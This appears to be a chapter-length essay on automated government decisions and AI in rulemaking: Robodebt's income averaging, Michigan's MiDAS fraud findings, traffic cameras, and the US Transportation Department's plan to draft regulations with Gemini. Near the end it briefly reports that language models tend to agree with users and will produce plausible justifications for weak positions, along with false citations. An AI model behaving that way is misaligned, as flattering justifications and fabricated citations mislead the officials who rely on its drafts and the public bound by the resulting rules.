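Automating traffic fines required a new law as well as new machines. Speeding had been a criminal offense, and a prosecutor had to deal with a particular driver. A 1989 act turned minor traffic offenses into administrative matters with fixed fines and made the registered owner of the car liable. Cameras can read license plates but cannot easily identify drivers, so this change let computers look up the owner and print the fine. An official had to consider the case only if the owner appealed.

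Automation moved discretion from officials to the designers of the systems. A student living away from home gets a larger grant, so somebody has to decide what counts as living away from home. An official would decide that for one student at a time, perhaps inconsistently, while a designer decides it once for every student when turning the statute into code. This removes favoritism and the effects of an official's bad mood, but a misreading of the law then affects everyone it covers, and the person who made it may be a programmer whom no legislature or court is watching. Bovens and Zouridis therefore wanted agencies to publish the decision rules in their systems and to keep a way of dealing with hardship.

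They limited their argument to agencies that make large numbers of routine legal decisions, leaving out work such as teaching and most policing. Both of their examples also had simple rules and good data. An Australian benefits agency later built a similar system with data that did not fit the law.

### Robodebt

Centrelink, the Australian benefits service, had long compared what recipients said they earned with what employers told the tax office. Richard Glenn, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) that the matching produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, investigated only the 20,000 or so it ranked as highest risk, because investigating the rest by hand would have cost too much.

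Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, describe what an investigation involved. A compliance officer asked the recipient for payslips. If these did not settle the matter, the officer generally used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer then typed the pay for each fortnight into a calculator, because Australian law sets benefits by fortnightly earnings. Officers could spread yearly earnings evenly over the period only after trying every other way to get the real figures.

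In early 2015 the department proposed to review every discrepancy since 2010–11. For 2016–17 it planned about 783,000 reviews, 39 times the previous yearly number. It expected most of the savings to come from ending its requests to employers, sending letters automatically and having recipients enter their own data. If recipients did not supply pay details, the system would use their average pay for the year. Meers and colleagues, who worked on the Ombudsman's investigation, call the decision to use averages instead of collecting payroll records "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system".

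The order of events supports them. From July 2015, a year before the online system opened, staff applied the new approach by hand. Glenn reports that they investigated 100,000 discrepancies in that phase, about five times the department's usual yearly number. Dropping the check had made each case much cheaper even before the system was automated.

**How averaging created debts.** Suppose a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and receives A$500 in each. She then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight. She earned nothing while on benefits, so she owes nothing. But if her employer gave the whole year as her period of employment, the system would divide her A$26,000 by 26 and assume she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. It would reduce each benefit payment by

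0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450,

which over 13 fortnights makes a debt of A$5,850. Under the scheme's original rules, an automatic 10 percent "recovery fee" could bring this to A$6,435.

Averaging does no harm to people with steady pay, and Glenn notes that it sometimes worked in the recipient's favor. But only 7 percent of recipients had stable fortnightly earnings, said Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, citing the department's own data when interviewed in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023). In 2014, before the scheme began, the department's analysts found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manual result, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not comply with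 the law. The proposal sent to the cabinet did not mention averaging.

The scheme moved the burden of proof from the department to the recipient, who had to show that the tax office's figure did not prove a debt, sometimes for work done five years earlier. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a legal blog's reprint of the commission's overview, notes that the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. Staff had also deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

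In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact. The department could therefore expect to decide most cases by averaging, even though it described averaging as a last resort. By January 27, 2017, the system had raised debts based on averages against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had processed. Some of them had logged on and confirmed the correct yearly total without knowing that the system would then average it.

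### What 20,000 a week counted

At its peak the scheme sent about 20,000 notices a week, as many as the cases staff had previously investigated in a year. Sources disagree about what these notices were. LSJ, the magazine of the New South Wales Law Society, calls them debt notifications. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) calls them debt collection notices. The royal commission's overview uses the vaguer word "notifications".

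Meers and colleagues write that the system "generated approximately 20,000 letters per week". These were initial letters asking people to explain a discrepancy. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, from a Senate committee's 2017 inquiry, gives the same number and explains that the automatic letter asked recipients to update their details online. A debt came later if the discrepancy remained. The Ombudsman's count of debt notices is consistent with this reading. In 2016, the department sent debt notices under the new system to 126,571 people, or about 7,300 a week if nearly all of them went out after the full rollout began in September.

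The widely reported "20 percent error rate" was the share of first letters sent in the second half of 2016 that did not lead to a debt. About 80 percent did. Glenn reasonably objected to calling the 20 percent errors, since a letter that asks a question is not wrong if the answer clears the recipient, and about the same share of manual investigations had ended without a debt. But the 80 percent figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because it could include people who never answered and were given debts calculated from averaged income. Glenn judged the debts accurate on the information the department had. The royal commission later found that officials had misled his office about the legal advice on averaging.

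### What the scheme cost

In the 2015 budget, the government promised that the package containing Robodebt would save A$1.7 billion over five years. In the first half of 2016–17, the department asked for A$300 million and recovered A$24 million. Repayment plans as low as A$5 a week explain part of the gap. The royal commission also pointed out that staff had already been reviewing 20,000 high-risk cases each year, and that these had probably contained most of the money. The other 280,000 cases were cheap to pursue but worth much less.

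The work returned as phone calls from people who could not use the website, and the department had to hire short-term and agency staff to answer them. The online component was "an abject failure", according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary.

Estimates of the number of people affected vary. Carney gives 794,000 unlawful debts, worth A$1.751 billion, against about 526,000 people. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a royal commission, gives A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, of whom the government pursued about 381,000 for almost A$752 million. The total debts are nearly the same, so the lower count may leave out people with small or only partly averaged debts.

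The royal commission estimated that the government spent A$971 million on running and unwinding the scheme and lost about A$565 million after subtracting what it saved, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. In June 2026 a judge approved another settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Adding this settlement to the commission's figure brings the net cost to about A$1.1 billion. SBS News puts the total at more than A$2.4 billion, which is roughly the sum of the A$1.75 billion in debts, the new settlement and an earlier one of A$112 million. Its total therefore probably includes money the government was never entitled to. None of these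 figures measures the harm to recipients, some of whom went without food or died by suicide.

### Why appeals did not stop it

Anyone with a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but hardly anyone did. Carney combines the number of debts with the royal commission's work on appeals to calculate that the tribunal dealt with 0.05 percent of the unlawful debts. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. Together these decisions amount to 0.07 percent of Carney's 794,000 debts.

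People who appealed often won, but their wins had little effect on anyone else. First-level hearings were private, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. In March 2017 Carney, then a tribunal member, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal this or any other adverse first-level ruling, and it did not tell other tribunal members about them. In May 2018 officials recommended against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department corrected the individual debt and kept averaging for everyone else. A larger tribunal would have helped more individuals but would not by itself have ended the scheme.

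The government stopped raising debts solely from income averages in November 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear path to review for people affected by automatic decisions, publication of the rules in the software, and a body to audit such systems. Bovens and Zouridis had asked for published decision rules two decades earlier. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions and can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Kyrou, then president of the old tribunal, was confident that these and related changes would prevent a repetition.

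Robodebt's software followed fixed business rules and used no machine learning. The royal commission called the rules "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Senior officials made the scheme's main error when they chose which evidence was good enough.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made nearly the same mistake at about the same time, but it accused people of fraud as well as overpayment. In October 2013 it switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each week, but employers reported wages by the quarter. According to the claims a federal appeals court described in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks in that quarter. A person who had truthfully reported no income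 before starting a job could therefore appear to have lied.

The system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and allowed ten days for a reply. Failure to reply could lead to a finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. Robert Charette (2018) reports in *IEEE Spectrum* that the agency's penalty fund grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year.

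The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from two years of operation and released the results in August 2017:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The often-quoted 93 percent error rate comes from an earlier review of 22,427 of the fully automatic findings. The automatic cases and those involving staff may have differed in kind, so the gap between their error rates, 85 and 44 percent, does not measure exactly how much human review helped. Still, the findings that involved staff were wrong almost half the time. Staff worked with the same questionnaires and wage data as the computer, and having a person confirm a computer's suggestion is a weak safeguard.

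Michigan stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015, after about two years, and refunded around $21 million. It also changed its law so that a discrepancy found by a computer can no longer support a fraud finding unless an employee examines the facts. The state's supreme court did not allow the claimants' suit for damages until 2022, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million.

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 requires agencies that match federal records to verify a result independently before they cut someone's benefits, and to give the person notice and time to contest it. The act does not cover a state agency that uses only its own files and employers' reports. Australia passed its own data-matching law in 1990, but the department told the Ombudsman that it ran its income matching outside that law, under voluntary guidelines.

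### Traffic cameras in China

A traffic camera provides better evidence than either benefits system, because it records the offense itself. In 2005 Du Baoliang, a vegetable seller in Beijing, discovered that he owed 10,500 yuan for 105 violations. For about ten months he had broken the same rule each time he passed the same camera on his usual route, and nobody had told him. An officer on the corner would have stopped him on the first day, but fines from the camera accumulated for months without changing what he did.

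In 2021, posts spread online claiming that a camera at a confusing expressway fork in the southern city of Foshan had caught 620,000 drivers in a year. The traffic police put the number at about 184,000 violations, which is still around 500 a day. When so many drivers make the same mistake, the road markings are a likely cause, but an agency that collects fines for the mistake has little reason to repaint them.

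China's legislature revised the Administrative Penalty Law in January 2021, and the new version took effect on July 15. Article 41 restricts the use of evidence from electronic monitoring equipment. An agency must have the equipment reviewed on legal and technical grounds, place it reasonably, mark it clearly and announce its location. The records must be true, clear, complete and accurate, and officials must review them before using them as evidence. The agency must also inform the person promptly and make it easy for them to look up the violation and respond.

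On paper, these rules address what went wrong for Du and for the drivers in Foshan, but they don't specify how careful the review has to be. An officer who approves a photograph every few seconds might satisfy the wording, and image-reading AI can now do much of the sorting beforehand. Still, the law requires the agency to examine its evidence first, while Australia's Robodebt scheme used weak evidence unless the recipient could produce something better.

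### Why some systems worked better

In all these programs, an agency obtained records made by others or captured by machines, compared them cheaply, and acted unless the person objected. Few people object, so the number of enforcement actions could grow much faster than the staff. The results varied mainly with how well the records fit the legal question.

| System | Evidence | What the law asks | If nobody replies |
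|---|---|---|---|
| US tax matching | Yearly income | Yearly income | Tax bill, after a chance to go to court |
| Dutch traffic fines | Photograph of a plate | Whether the owner's car broke a rule | The fine stands |
| Robodebt | Income over a year or job period | Income in each fortnight | Debt from averaged income |
| MiDAS | Quarterly wages | Weekly income and intent to deceive | Fraud finding and penalty |

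The tax office also decides against people who do not reply, so this practice does not by itself ruin a matching program. It does less damage when the evidence is good and someone has screened it. When the evidence is poor, people are charged with debts because information is missing, and those least able to answer a letter are the most likely to be charged.

Cheap detection also failed to expand enforcement in several cases. Record matching detects little cash income because there is no second record to compare. The American police departments that Garicano and Heaton studied computerized their records but did not solve more crimes, since a database of arrests does not identify a burglar. Tax matching shrank when the IRS lost examiners. Voters or judges sometimes had enforcement cameras removed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted about 540 American communities with red-light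 cameras in 2012 and around 350 a decade later, although speed cameras spread over the same years. Drivers resented the red-light fines, some courts objected to how cities issued them, and several states banned the cameras, even though they had not become more expensive or less accurate.

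## Writing rules with AI: the steps that speed up and the steps that do not

Traffic cameras and matching programs apply existing rules to millions of people at little extra cost. Writing a new rule can take years, as the silica standard did, and produces one long document that a court can strike down for a gap in its reasoning. Language models produce long documents in minutes, and in 2025 leaders at the US Department of Transportation (DOT), whose rules cover aircraft, pipelines and freight trains, came to see rulemaking as an obvious use for them.

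### The Transportation Department's plan

In December 2025 more than 100 Department of Transportation employees, including division heads and senior lawyers, watched a demonstration of the department's version of Google Gemini. ProPublica reported on it the next month, drawing on interviews with six staff members and department records. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. He asked the audience for a topic and typed in keywords, and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency publishes a draft rule. One employee recalled that the document appeared to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

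That text is the rule people must obey. Most of the rest of the document is the preamble, which explains and defends the rule. Gemini had apparently written this explanation for a rule that did not exist, and the presenter reportedly called most of what goes into preambles "word salad".

The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set out the targets at a meeting in January, according to notes that ProPublica reviewed. He said that getting a draft rule from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to a complete draft ready for OIRA in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, not a perfect rule or even a very good one. He added, "We're flooding the zone." Neither he nor the department answered ProPublica's questions.

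Several employees were alarmed. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department also had fewer people to check drafts. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the change of administration, including more than 100 attorneys.

One staff member told ProPublica that DOT had already used AI to draft a then-unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). As of autumn 2026, no published rule was publicly known to have been drafted by Gemini. The use DOT has disclosed is narrower. Its AI plans list a system that sorts public comments and detects their sentiment, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), SEJ's extract from a Bloomberg report.

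The lack of a known example is weak evidence that none exists. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports new National Archives guidance that exempts AI use for "personal convenience" from recordkeeping rules. A lawyer's first draft from Gemini might or might not qualify. The plan may also have been partly for show. Zerzan called DOT the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

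### How long a rule takes

Nobody knows how much of rulemaking is writing. None of the four agencies studied in GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) routinely tracked staff hours by rule. GAO could only measure how long the whole process took for 16 randomly selected rules that the agencies had recently issued. These rules took about four years on average from start to final publication, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen.

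Rules took an average of just over one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), just over three at DOT, five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and seven at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These averages are rough because each covers only four rules. The SEC may have been faster partly because it does not have to send its rules to OIRA, but its rules also covered simpler matters, such as online shareholder forums. For most of the 16 rules, the work before the proposal took at least as long as the work after it.

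Studies that measure from a later starting point, or include routine rules, find shorter times. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* puts the median at 13 months from proposal to final rule. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes political scientists Jason and Susan Yackee's analysis of 14,495 rules begun between 1988 and 2006, most of which agencies finished well within two years. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen found an average of about two and a half years for economically significant rules (broadly, those with a yearly effect of $100 million or more), measured from a rule's first listing in the government's regulatory agenda.

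Scholars disagree about whether procedure causes the delay. The ossification thesis is that it does, and that it discourages agencies from making rules at all. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, examined federal rules from 1950 to 1990 and found little support for it. The legal scholar Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that people who know the agencies well see serious problems, and that the important rules are the ones that take many years. Both can be right, since a few dozen slow rules barely change an average taken over thousands of quick, minor ones.

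An agency can improve its office work and still not issue rules any sooner. The FAA reformed its internal procedures in 1998, without AI, to speed up its rulemaking. According to AIN's *GAO: reforms have not sped FAA rulemaking* (2007), the median times for the proposed and final stages both rose over the next three years, even though the agency published fewer rules.

### Before the proposal

**Legal authority.** A model can search the statute that authorizes a rule, its history and the related court decisions far faster than a lawyer can, but checking the answer takes time. Jordan Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, points out that a lawyer can easily confirm that a rule fits one court decision, but would have to redo much of the research to confirm that it fits every relevant precedent. Ascher works on administrative law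 at the policy group Governing for Impact.

The law sets no general time limit here, and the wait is often for a manager's approval. Agencies told GAO that rulemaking generally begins once management approves a concept document. The work before that approval has no fixed length and is sometimes a major part of the whole process.

**Evidence.** AI can summarize the published research on a hazard in an afternoon, but it cannot supply measurements that nobody has taken. The EPA based two drinking-water rules on the work of an expert panel that had met years before the agency proposed them. Those rules were part of a group of seven for which panels, public meetings, travel and analysis cost more than $13 million. OSHA needs a year or more to get a survey approved. Part of that time is fixed by the Paperwork Reduction Act, which generally requires 60 days' public notice and then another 30 for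 questions put to ten or more people or firms.

**Economic analysis.** A model can build the spreadsheets, rerun them under other assumptions and write up the results. People still have to choose the assumptions, such as how to value an avoided death, and industry and advocacy groups fight over those choices. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that economically significant rules took 41 percent longer than average. Those with an advance notice, which asks for the public's views before the agency proposes a rule, took 4.4 years, twice as long as those without one. Legal Planet cautions that the advance notice may not cause the delay, because agencies may issue one mainly for rules that were going to be difficult anyway.

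**Drafting.** The 20-minute figure for Gemini applies to this step. Given the statute, the evidence and the agency's decisions, a current model could plausibly write most of a preamble and keep the definitions consistent across hundreds of pages. The draft then goes to managers at the responsible DOT agency, and then to the Secretary's office. Those officials read no faster than before, and they may have more to read if longer drafts take no extra effort to write.

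### Review, comment and reply

**First OIRA review.** OIRA and other departments normally have 90 days to review a significant rule, though this can be extended. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), a free-market think tank's yearly survey of regulation, puts the typical review at roughly two and a half months. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *OIRA Tracker Fact Sheet* (2026) gives an average of 70 days for Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, though one, on credit ratings, had been at OIRA for 358 days.

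AI could help reviewers find conflicts with other agencies' rules, but it would be less help in settling them. Of the 12 rules in GAO's sample that went through OIRA review, ten changed, five of them in the regulatory text. For example, the FDA's draft rule on dietary supplements required firms to keep reserve samples for three years, and the version after review required two. Such a change takes seconds to type, but officials have to agree on it first.

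**Notice and comment.** The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs federal rulemaking, sets no minimum length for the comment period. A 1993 executive order recommends at least 60 days for most rules, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposals average 30 days. The period gives outsiders time to read the proposal and respond, so automating the agency's own work does not shorten it, though better software for outsiders might one day justify a shorter period.

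AI already does some of the work of answering public comments, and it could save a lot of time. DOT officials told GAO that they needed about a year and a half from the end of the comment period to the final rule. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to classify commenters by whether they support a proposal, oppose it or are neutral. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. Software now sorts comments quickly and, in his view, rather effectively.

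Sorting comments is easier than answering them. The agency must respond to every significant comment, and one good objection may require its economists to redo their analysis. A court can strike down a rule because the agency ignored an important point, so a summary that covers 99 percent of the record may still miss the comment that matters. Ascher suggests running models on the records of past rulemakings and comparing their summaries with what agency staff found at the time. This would give a useful average error rate, but it could not guarantee that any particular summary is accurate.

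An agency could also use the software to avoid hearing objections. Jonathan Walter, of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, warned that officials could instruct a model to discard any comment that mentions race or gender. He spoke after a lawsuit revealed that government staff had used ChatGPT answers of under 120 characters to pick grants to cancel.

**Final review and effective date.** OIRA reviews a significant rule a second time before final publication, under the same time limits. The rule usually cannot take effect until 30 days after publication. For major rules, a category similar to economically significant rules, a separate law extends the wait to 60 days to give Congress time to object.

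### How much sooner the rule is final

Suppose a rule takes 36 months from start to final publication, close to the DOT average in GAO's sample, with half of that time before the proposal and half after. Suppose also that each OIRA review takes two and a half months, the comment period lasts two months, and writing takes six months, not counting research, analysis and internal argument. The six-month figure is a guess, since no agency measures writing time.

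If AI makes the writing instantaneous, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of

1 / (1 − 6/36) = 1.2,

and the rule is final after 30 months. DOT's 30-day target is far more ambitious, because it covers everything from the idea to the draft that goes to OIRA. The last two rows of this table assume that DOT meets it.

| What becomes faster | Months to final rule | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 1 |
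| Writing takes no time | 30 | 1.2 |
| Idea to OIRA in one month | 21.5 | 1.7 |
| Idea to OIRA in one month, and comments to OIRA in one month | 9 | 4 |

In the last row, review and comment take up seven of the nine months. Whether a rule takes 30 months or nine depends almost entirely on whether AI can also shorten the research, the economic analysis and the internal debate. A month may be enough for that work when the rule is a small technical correction. No agency has come close to doing it in a month for a rule such as the silica standard, which needed site visits in many industries.

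Low priority, which explained some of OSHA's delays, also limits how much time AI can save. Faster drafting does not help a rule that an agency has set aside for a year, unless the agency set it aside because its staff were busy with other writing.

### Many rules at once

Zerzan's phrase about flooding the zone suggests that he cared about the number of rules as well as their speed. The two are linked by a simple identity, which people who study queues call Little's law:

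rules finished per year = rules in progress ÷ years per rule.

An agency with 30 rules in progress, each taking three years, finishes ten a year. If AI halves the staff time that each rule needs, the same people can handle 60 at once and finish 20 a year, even if every rule still takes three years. The extra rules would begin to appear only after three years, which is most of a presidential term.

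Fixed waiting periods do not limit how many rules can move forward at once, because a hundred comment periods can run at the same time. Leahey (2026), in *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed*, counted 637 that closed in September 2026. The limits come from the people whose attention every rule needs, such as reviewers at OIRA, an agency's few experts on a subject, and the officials who must approve the result.

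OIRA could review more rules than it does now. It completed 449 reviews in 2025, compared with 669 in the last year of Trump's first term. At 449 reviews a year and 75 days each, about 92 are under way on an average day. If submissions doubled and OIRA still completed only 449 reviews a year, the backlog would grow by more than one a day. But OIRA can also review each rule less closely. Crews notes that in the early 1990s it handled considerably more rules and spent less time on each.

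Ascher argues that an agency should use a model only as much as its staff can check the output, because oversight means little if they receive more text than they can evaluate. Nothing forces an agency to respect that limit. If "good enough" is the standard, one lawyer can approve ten drafts in the time it would take to read one carefully, and the errors the lawyer misses appear later, in court or in an accident.

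### Skipping the fixed delays

The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency issue a rule without a proposal when it has "good cause" to find notice and comment impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies often used this and similar exceptions long before AI. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules published from 2003 to 2010 had no notice of proposed rulemaking.

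An interim final rule takes effect first and invites comments afterward. A direct final rule takes effect unless someone objects. A temporary rule lasts for a limited time, like the Coast Guard's safety zones around fireworks displays. In September 2026 Leahey counted eight interim final, three direct final and 28 temporary rules, about 18 percent of that month's 216 final rules. They imposed about a tenth of the duties in that month's final rules, so most of them were minor.

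In October 2025 OIRA tried to widen the exception for repeals. Its memo *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* set a presumptive limit on OIRA's review of 28 days for deregulatory actions that rest on a factual record and 14 days for repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face. OIRA told agencies to repeal these unlawful rules without notice and comment, reasoning that no comment could make an illegal rule legal. It also noted that rules that relieve a restriction can take effect without a 30-day wait.

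The reasoning is sound for a rule that a court has already struck down, but the memo also covers rules that the agency itself now considers unlawful, provided its position has "a reasonably good chance of success on the merits". Opponents of a repeal would often use their comments to dispute that the rule is unlawful. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, and others have asked what the shorter reviews would lose. The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025) lists coordination between agencies and accountability to the president among the purposes of OIRA's review.

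Faster drafting saves a larger share of the total time when these exceptions apply. Suppose a repeal takes six weeks to write and two weeks to review, with no comment period. If AI makes the writing instantaneous, the total falls from eight weeks to two, so the repeal is four times faster. The same improvement made the 36-month rule only 1.2 times faster. For now, AI drafting should speed up the removal of rules more than the addition of new ones, because a new obligation usually has to go through the full procedure. A later administration could try to stretch the good-cause exception to cover new obligations, though it would have a harder legal case.

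Permission to skip steps has not been enough. In the same memo, OIRA complained that agencies did not appear to be "fully maximizing their energy" in carrying out the president's earlier orders to repeal unlawful rules. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, had proposed in a 2025 presentation to use AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations, with software drafting the documents and attorneys editing them. The attorneys would still have had to decide which rules to repeal and defend each choice.

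### Can a language model supply the reasons?

The argument for using models in rulemaking is that much of the work resembles what they already do well. Preambles explain legal and technical ideas that people have written about at length, and summarizing such material is one of the things models do best. Models can also argue against a proposal before its opponents do, whereas a junior employee may hesitate to do so in front of a boss. Ascher, though skeptical of DOT's plan, compares models to law clerks and research assistants, whose drafts senior officials have always used and corrected. An agency with two lawyers might write better rules with such help.

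A court will set aside a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026), Ascher argues that a model's false citations and misreadings of documents are the kind of error that gets a rule struck down. Ascher also argues that an agency must make sure the model's reasoning holds, not just proofread its output, and that this could take about as much human work as an ordinary rulemaking. Ascher admits that no court has yet ruled on whether agencies have this duty.

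The argument based on AI errors is getting weaker as models improve, and Ascher says the same of general claims about what models can and cannot do. But a rule still has to survive opponents who will search it for a single bad citation and can use the same models to do so.

Another objection is that nobody can see how a model reached its conclusion. Lauren McFerran, of the AFL-CIO's technology institute, said at a panel covered by Government Executive that this could trouble a court trying to establish whether the agency had reasoned properly. The objection is strong where a model's output serves as evidence, such as a forecast of how many crashes a rule will prevent, because the agency must then defend the model itself. It is weaker for drafting, because judges normally review the reasons an agency published and rarely inquire into what its officials were thinking. If the reasons are sound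 and officials really did adopt them, it is hard to see why it should matter whether a model wrote the first draft.

Whether officials really adopt reasons they did not work out themselves is harder to settle. Models tend to agree with their users and will write a plausible argument for a weak position if asked. An official who has already decided to repeal a rule can get 100 pages of justification without coming across the fact that would have changed the decision. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, says, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Human staff also write justifications for decisions their superiors have already made, but a staff lawyer who spends three months on a preamble has many chances to notice that the rule will not work and say so. DOT proposed to do that drafting in 20 minutes. No study has measured how often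 problems noticed during drafting lead to changes in a rule.

Ascher's test is to use a model only where checking its work takes clearly less effort than doing the work. By that test, a model may draft the description of an industry or the history of a statute, but it should not choose the exposure limit or be the only reader of the comments. Ascher also wants reviewers to see the prompts behind a draft, so they can tell whether someone asked the model for a particular conclusion.

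### Fewer steps in the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates set out to use AI in a lawmaking process with far fewer procedural steps. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build an AI system for drafting and revising laws. The plan was to connect federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public-service data, so that the system could track a law's effects and suggest amendments.

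The government forecast that this would speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent. That could mean 70 percent less time per law, which is 3.3 times as fast, or 70 percent more laws in the same time, which is 1.7 times as fast. To reach 3.3, AI would have to cut the total time by at least 70 percent, and faster drafting alone could not do that for the 36-month American rule.

It is more plausible in the Emirates, where the cabinet prepares federal bills and has no close equivalent of the American duty to publish a proposal and answer the public's objections or risk losing in court. The rulers appoint half of the 40-member Federal National Council, which discusses bills and can suggest changes but cannot block them. The comparison is loose because the Emirati bills are national laws, while American agencies write regulations under existing laws. Having fewer steps also gives fewer people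 a chance to catch a mistake before it becomes law.

Even this system has a step that drafting software cannot shorten. The constitution requires the Supreme Council, made up of the rulers of the seven emirates, to ratify federal laws. Its decisions on substantive matters need five votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai.

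## How much regulation follows when writing and complying both become cheap

Faster drafting adds rules only if officials want more, have the legal power to issue them and can impose the cost on those who must obey. American agencies issued an average of 4,596 final rules a year in the 1990s, before most of today's office software existed. In 2025 they issued 2,441, the fewest since record-keeping began in the 1970s, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Numbers of rules and page counts in the Federal Register*. Rules have grown longer, so the amount of regulation fell less than the number of rules, if it fell at all. The cost of producing text explains neither this trend nor the page counts since 1950.

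Much of the latest drop was political. Agencies published 3,248 final rules in 2024, President Biden's last full year in office. Early in 2025, President Trump ordered them to eliminate ten existing regulations for every new one. Some decline was likely anyway, because new presidents usually pause their predecessor's unfinished rules. Still, the drop came while language models were improving quickly.

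Legal authority has also narrowed. Until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Early figures in *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the government now wins about half of its disputes over what a statute means, down from about 70 percent. In one case, Texas trade associations argue that OSHA has no constitutional authority to issue workplace safety rules at all. If courts agreed, better drafting would not help OSHA replace its silica standard.

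### Cheap compliance as a reason for more rules

AI could also make rules cheaper to follow, which the blogger mkbaio argues strengthens the case for regulation. If AI can correctly fill in a complicated tax form for a few cents, it becomes reasonable to add a hundred special cases that each reward some small public benefit, such as a tiny tax break for planting the bushes that absorb the most carbon dioxide. Today, claiming and administering such a break would cost far more than the bushes are worth to the climate.

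The argument can be written as a simple test. Let B be a rule's benefit, p the cost of its paperwork to both citizens and the state, and q all its other costs. The rule is worth having if B is greater than p + q. If AI makes the paperwork k times cheaper, the test becomes

B > p/k + q.

Suppose a tax break encourages householders to plant bushes that bring the public $5 a year per garden, after subtracting the cost of planting them. Claiming it takes 20 minutes of a householder's time, worth $10, and processing the claim costs the tax office $1, so the provision loses $6 per garden. If AI does both jobs for ten cents in total, the provision gains $4.90 per garden. These figures exclude the tax break itself because it only moves money from the state to the householder. Claiming a hundred such tax breaks by hand would take a householder about 33 hours.

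The example leaves out the cost of checking that the bushes exist. An inspector's visit would cost far more than $5, and a photograph is poor proof now that AI can fake one. The argument works best where reliable records already show the relevant fact, as with wages that an employer reports.

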